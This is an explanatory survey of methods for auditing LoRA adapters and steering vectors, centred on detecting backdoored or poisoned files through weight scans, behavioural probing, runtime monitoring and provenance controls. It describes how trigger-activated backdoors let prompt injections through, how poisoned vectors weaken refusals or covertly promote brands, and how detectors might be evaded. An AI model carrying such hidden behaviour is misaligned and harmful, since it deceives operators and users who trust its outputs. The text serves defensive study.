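Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, attaches a second adapter to the model alongside the one under inspection. They made thousands of adapters with known effects and trained the second adapter, R, to minimise

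L(R) = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(y<sub>i</sub> | q; M<sub>i</sub> + R)

where M<sub>i</sub> is the model with the i-th adapter, q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and y<sub>i</sub> is the right answer. If one adapter made the model talk about basketball, R had to make "basketball" the likely answer when attached to that model.

In the first test, each adapter made the model bring up a topic only when the user's message began with a particular code, and behave normally otherwise. Goel and colleagues trained R on 4,660 such adapters and tested it on 100 others. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with R and 1.21 when they asked the model without R. Asking the model 20 ordinary questions without the code hardly helped. The method also worked when an invisible character replaced the code, although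 R had not been trained on that kind of trigger.

In the second test, the adapters had been trained on 100 news stories about an invented event, and R had to supply the headline. R did this well too, but only if Goel and colleagues had trained it to produce headlines. The table gives the scores on Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| R trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
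| R trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the model without R | 1.21 | 1.00 |

An inspector would therefore have to know roughly what kind of change to look for. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training data might help, but they haven't tested this.

R also couldn't learn to report the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained it to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five models. Guessing would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, so R did no better than chance. The results suggest that triggers may be harder to report because a model can recognise the right code without being able to work backwards to it, just as a program can check a password without storing it in readable form.

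This omission could mislead an operator. Suppose an adapter makes the kettle shop's summaries praise one brand, but only when a review contains a certain phrase. The method might correctly report the brand. The shop would then check its ordinary summaries, find no favouritism and perhaps dismiss the report as a mistake.

### Reading an adapter's weights without running it

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) examined the weights directly in *W2T*, which would be useful for sorting large collections of poorly documented adapters. Their first problem was that different files can contain the same adapter, because LoRA stores two matrices, B and A, but only their product affects the model. In the earlier example, B was the column (0, 2) and A the row (1, 0). Doubling B and halving A gives (0, 4) and (0.5, 0), which have the same product. Comparing the two files number by number would show changes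 in both matrices, even though the model behaves identically.

W2T converts the product into a standard form:

BA = Σ<sub>k</sub> σ<sub>k</sub>u<sub>k</sub>v<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup>

Each term reads the input along one direction, v<sub>k</sub>, and writes to the output along another, u<sub>k</sub>, with strength σ<sub>k</sub>. Both files in the example have a single term, with v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and σ = 2. A small transformer then takes these terms as input and predicts facts about the adapter.

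It could predict accuracy on school science questions to within 0.32 percentage points on average, for adapters trained on the same questions with different settings. It was much worse at identifying what language adapters had learned from, scoring 61% for adapters trained on texts expressing particular emotions, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. It scored 90% for adapters that taught an image generator facial features, so the stronger evidence that it can identify what an adapter learned comes from images.

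W2T gives labels and scores rather than descriptions, and it can't report a behaviour missing from its list of labels. An adapter with excellent predicted accuracy on science questions could also weaken refusals. Han and colleagues advise using such tools as aids, not as final judgements about a model's intent or safety.

### Steering vectors and their examples

When a steering vector is built from labelled examples, an auditor can read the examples to see what went into it. Suppose the kettle shop subtracts the average activation of texts without telephone numbers from the average of texts with them. If every text with a telephone number is also an angry complaint, the vector will contain a direction for anger as well, and the auditor may notice this from the texts. The auditor can also run the same texts through the model, repeat the subtraction and check that the result matches the shop's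 file.

The examples behind a vector trained by gradient descent are just as readable, but the vector also depends on the starting numbers, the order of the examples and the length of training. RePS, the method that trains one vector to both add and suppress a concept, also picks its steering factors at random during training. Unless the shop recorded all these settings, an auditor who repeated the training would get a different vector and have to decide whether the difference matters.

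When an auditor recomputes a vector from its source data, an exact match proves only where the vector came from. Xiong and colleagues built their JSON vector from 400 harmless requests about output format, yet it made Llama 2 more willing to answer harmful requests. An auditor could have read all 400 and reproduced the vector without finding anything wrong.

Several methods try to describe activations in words, and some of them might work on steering vectors. Goel and colleagues modelled their approach on LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. They also cite SelfIE and Patchscopes, which need no such training; InSPEcT is a version of Patchscopes. Fonseca Rivera and Africa provide more direct evidence that models can read steering vectors. They trained detection adapters, and their best model could usually name the concept behind an unfamiliar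 vector. But that training taught models to recognise particular directions, so a model trained to read difference-of-means vectors may fail on vectors trained by gradient descent.

These descriptions can be hard to test. Goel and colleagues cite a 2025 warning by Millicent Li and others that many tests of such methods may not measure whether a description draws on information held only in the activations. A describer that also has clues from the surrounding text can give the right answer without reading the activations. With a steering vector, testers can avoid this problem by supplying the vector alone, and they know the right answer because they built the vector.

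A correct name for a vector can leave out its most important effect. "Answer in JSON" would accurately describe Xiong and colleagues' vector, but it omits the vector's effect on refusals.

### Keeping a written specification beside the vector

Instead of translating a vector into text, an operator can write a specification of what the vector is meant to do and keep it with the vector. Colleagues can review the specification, publish it and compare versions, as they can with a system prompt. But unlike a system prompt, the specification is not part of the model's input, so the operator has to test whether the vector matches it.

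Patel and colleagues propose three measures for comparing a soft prompt with a text version of it. One is the distance between the vectors and the nearest token embeddings, which is useless against a dishonest supplier because Khashabi and colleagues showed that prompts can be trained to keep that distance small. Another is the difference in task performance, which can hide disagreements. If the kettle shop's vector and its specification each lead to 95 good summaries out of 100, they may fail on different reviews and so disagree on as many as ten.

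The third and most informative measure compares outputs on the same inputs. The shop would run its model on each set of reviews once with the vector and once with the specification as a written prompt. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, the shop should also run the written prompt a second time, as Pape and colleagues did, to see how much variation is normal.

This comparison works best when the vector is supposed to reproduce a prompt. Many soft prompts are useful because they get results that written text can't. On the varied tasks that Kongsomjit and colleagues used, the trained prompts scored 0.7 and the written instructions about 0.2, so most outputs would differ even if the instructions were fully accurate. For such a vector, the shop has to check the outputs against each clause of the specification instead of expecting them to match those from the written instructions.

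Ordinary reviews will not test every clause of the specification. If one clause says to mention a recall only when the manufacturer has confirmed it, the shop needs reviews with confirmed recalls, unconfirmed recalls and no recalls. It should also look for behaviour that the specification doesn't mention. For example, it could check for favouritism towards a brand by swapping the brand names in a set of reviews and seeing whether anything else changes in the summaries. The people who trained the vector should not write these tests, because they could train it to pass them.

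Testing at random is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a vector causes a fault on a fraction r of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

If a fault occurs on one input in 1,000, the chance of missing it is 37% after 1,000 random tests and still 5% after 3,000. Random tests may never trigger a fault that needs a secret phrase. The next section discusses backdoor scanners, which are designed to find such faults.

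The operator also has to repeat the comparison whenever the vector changes. Retraining a soft prompt from a different random start can change every number in it while the written specification stays the same, so comparing versions of the specification won't reveal any shift in behaviour. If the new vector's outputs don't match the specification, people can read the specification and check the outputs, and the operator can correct whichever is wrong.

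## Detecting tampered vectors and adapters

Hostile text can't modify a vector or an adapter, but an operator can still install a file that an attacker made. Many operators download these files instead of training their own. Public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded LoRA adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Steering vectors are shared on a smaller scale. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes ready-made vectors on Hugging Face for popular open-weight models, and a widely used program, llama.cpp, that applies a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. People also share the example texts that others use to compute vectors.

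Suppose the kettle shop downloads an adapter for summarising reviews. A colleague would spot the instruction "favour our brand" in a system prompt but wouldn't spot its equivalent in the adapter's numbers, and methods for describing an adapter in words are still limited. Malware scanners don't help either because, as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out, they look for code that runs when the file loads and don't check what the weights make the model do.

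### What tampered files have done

An adapter with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Lelle tested adapters that teach a model to detect prompt injection. The ones with a backdoor were still about 95% accurate on ordinary messages, so an operator who checked only that accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But the most reliable backdoors let through every injection that contained the trigger.

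Steering vectors can also have a hidden second effect. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested vectors computed from poisoned example texts on two models, using four advertised effects, such as answering in Spanish, for each model. The vectors produced these effects about as well as clean ones. But the steered models also complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests. With clean vectors, they complied with less than 11% in seven of the eight cases.

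In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a tampered steering plugin that made models refuse harmful requests more reliably, as advertised, but also made them promote a chosen brand in shopping advice. The promotion succeeded up to 97.8% of the time, and a test of refusals alone would have missed it.

### Scanning an adapter's weights

A weight scanner checks the weights for signs of a backdoor, so it doesn't need to know the trigger or run the model. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 13,300 adapters and trained a classifier on adapter weights. The classifier was nearly 100% accurate on the benchmark in most cases, but it detected none of the adapters from a later attack, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

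In February 2026, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, proposed a simpler detector that reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. It works as follows:

1. Take the adapter's changes to four attention matrices in layer 21, which produce the queries, keys, values and output. Each change is a product BA.
2. Split each product into separate terms with strengths σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub> and so on, from largest to smallest, as W2T does.
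3. Compute five statistics for each matrix: the largest strength σ<sub>1</sub>; the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries); the largest strength's share of the total, σ<sub>1</sub>/Σσ<sub>k</sub>; the entropy −Σπ<sub>k</sub> log π<sub>k</sub>, where π<sub>k</sub> = σ<sub>k</sub>/Σσ<sub>j</sub>; and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme.
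4. Put the 20 statistics on a common scale and combine them into a score, 1/(1 + e<sup>−(w·x + b)</sup>), where x holds the statistics and w and b are fitted on adapters known to be clean or poisoned.
5. Flag the adapter if its score reaches a threshold.

A simple rule linking a trigger to a response may dominate the adapter's change to the model. Suppose an adapter has four terms with strengths 7, 1, 1 and 1. The largest accounts for 70% of the total, and the entropy of the shares is 0.94. If all four strengths were 2.5, each would account for 25% and the entropy would be 1.39.

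Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set the threshold using adapters held back from the fitting. If all the poisoned adapters score higher than all the clean ones, they place the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. For example, if those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.35. If the scores overlap, they choose the threshold that maximizes the share of poisoned adapters caught minus the share of clean adapters wrongly flagged.

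The detector made no errors in the final test on any of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, calibration used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the test used 50 of each. The poisoned test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as those used for calibration, so the result doesn't show how well the detector handles other kinds. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to rule out a false alarm rate that would matter on a large site. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 50, and on a site with 100,000 clean adapters it would flag about 5,000.

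The detector also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to avoid the pattern the detector looks for, but leave this case unresolved.

### Probing an adapter's behaviour

In May 2026, Lelle compared weight scanning with behavioural probing, which runs the adapter on inputs that might set off a backdoor. The probing test put each of 21 phrases in front of a set of known injections and recorded how often the adapter let them through. Its two statistics were the average rate across all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. If the adapter let through 42% of the injections with one phrase and none with the other 20, the average would be 2% and the gap 40 points.

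Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to pass four clean adapters. The weight scan measured how much the adapter changed each of 196 matrices, and flagged adapters in which the sizes of these changes varied unusually widely. The table shows how many poisoned adapters each test caught. For Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the last column uses whichever weight statistic worked best.

| Model and trigger | Probing, some phrases like the trigger | Probing, no phrases like the trigger | Weight scan |
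|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, first trigger | 30 of 30 | 25 or 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first trigger | 6 of 6 | not reported | 9 of 19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, first trigger | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, second trigger | 3 of 3 | nearly blind | not reported |

The first trigger was a citation of a technical standard. Probing caught every backdoor when the probe phrases included similar citations. Without them, it missed four or five of the 30 adapters, depending on the statistic. All the missed backdoors were unreliable, of types whose average success rates ranged from about 31% to 56%.

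The second trigger consisted mostly of common words, and the backdoor responded only to close variants of it. When none of the phrases resembled this trigger, a clean adapter had a larger gap than two of the three poisoned ones. The clean adapter's gap was also above the threshold, so four clean adapters were too few to set the threshold reliably. The average rate worked somewhat better and detected two of the three poisoned adapters.

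A defender can't easily predict which phrases will be close enough to a trigger to activate the backdoor. On Llama, the backdoor responded to the first word of the first trigger. Several phrases chosen to be unlike the trigger happened to begin with that word, which explains the full score in the table.

The weight scan needed no guess about the trigger and caught all the adapters that probing had missed on the small Qwen model, but it failed on the larger one, where the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the backdoor did. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The rank-16 threshold caught none of the poisoned rank-8 adapters and flagged all the rank-32 adapters, including the clean ones. An operator can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but would need clean adapters of the same rank and base model for comparison. The scan's perfect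 score on Llama is weak evidence, because a meaningless statistic would separate three clean adapters from three poisoned ones one time in ten, and Lelle tried many statistics.

The two studies disagree about what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the strength of the largest term relative to the others was one useful sign. Lelle found that measures of this kind did little better than chance, although entropy was more informative. The studies used different tasks and models, and Lelle averaged over matrices throughout the model, which might hide a pattern confined to one layer. Neither group tested its detector on the other's adapters.

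### Monitoring an adapter in use

An operator can also look for triggers as requests arrive. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the product Ax, the first step of an adapter's calculation. At each place where the adapter is attached, they compute

s = m · log(1 + m/a)

where m is the largest size of Ax at any token in the prompt and a is its average size. If m is 10 and a is 5, s is 11. If a is only 1, so that one token stands out sharply, s is 24. The method watches the 5% of attachment points where s varies least across 40 ordinary prompts, and rejects any prompt whose average score there is unusually high.

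On 75 adapters with backdoors, across five models, the monitor rejected 98.5% of prompts containing a trigger and accepted 96.6% of clean prompts. If the scores had followed a bell curve, the threshold would have rejected only about one clean prompt in 1,000, but it rejected 34 in 1,000. Obidov and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the monitor.

All these tests should use the model as it will be deployed. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes adapters that passed an audit at full precision but produced the attacker's chosen decisions once the base model was quantised (compressed by storing its weights with fewer bits).

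### Checking a steering vector

A buyer of a steering vector might read the example texts it was made from, recompute the vector and try it on ordinary requests. The poisoned vectors of Aidakhmetov and colleagues would usually pass all three checks. The recomputed vector matches exactly because the tampering is in the texts. When the researchers asked a language model to audit the texts, it flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned ones, and 11 of those were versions of a single original. The model did flag all 128 openly harmful prompts, and it flagged no clean texts.

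They also recommend testing shared vectors on harmful requests. The operator should apply the vector at its intended strength and check whether the model refuses less often than it does without the vector. In their experiments, poisoned vectors led to harmful answers on at least 20% of requests on average, so even a small test would often reveal the problem. A high rate wouldn't prove tampering, since one clean vector led to harmful answers 25% of the time, but the operator has reason to reject a vector like that too.

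A quicker check measures the cosine between the vector and an estimated direction that suppresses refusals. The cosine was between −0.10 and 0.10 for the clean vectors and averaged 0.22 to 0.59 for the poisoned ones. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about this check and had to keep the cosine at or below 0.10. This attacker achieved only 3% of the original increase in harmful answers. The simulation covered one advertised effect on one model.

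The operator can also subtract the part of the vector that lies along this direction. This removed an average of 82% of the increase in harmful answers and changed the advertised effect by at most nine percentage points. The same repair did little for the ordinary vectors that Li and Kasneci tested, mostly under jailbreaks. The poisoned vectors were easier to repair because the attack had aligned them with the direction that the defence removes. The defence might not stop an attack that weakened refusals through another direction.

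None of these checks tests for favouritism towards a brand. Yan and colleagues propose a defence that suppresses unusual changes to the model's activations as it runs. It reduced their plugin's success rate by 80% in the configuration they tested. The brand-swapping test described earlier could also reveal the favouritism.

### Controls on where files come from

Some controls don't require anyone to interpret the numbers. One is to refuse files that can run code. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) gives direct evidence for this control, reporting four real malware samples found in shared models, one of which Hugging Face removed within two days. The safetensors format prevents code from running when a file loads. Accepting only plain vectors, and adding them with the shop's own software, should also exclude plugins like the one Yan and colleagues tested, which needs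 its own logic to decide when to promote a brand.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends signed files, hashes and records of where each component came from. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, and a signature links the file to whoever signed it. Both can reveal that someone swapped a file after its release, but a dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned file. These practices are well established in ordinary software, but nobody seems to have measured how many tampered vectors or adapters they would stop. Yan and colleagues audited eight steering libraries and distribution platforms and found no signature or hash checks in any of them.

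Recorded training data lets an operator confirm how a vector was made, but it doesn't rule out poisoned texts. Neither does computing the vector in-house if the texts come from a stranger. Writing the texts in-house removes that risk, and it needn't take long, since Aidakhmetov and colleagues used only 20 pairs per vector. The operator would still have to test refusals, because a vector made from harmless texts can weaken them by accident.

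Limits on who may load a file guard against a different risk, that an insider will replace a good vector with a bad one. The argument for these limits is based on incidents such as the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, not on experiments with vectors. The shop could require a second person to approve each new file, and could record the file's hash whenever the model starts. If someone later found a fault in a vector, the shop could use this record to identify the summaries it had affected.
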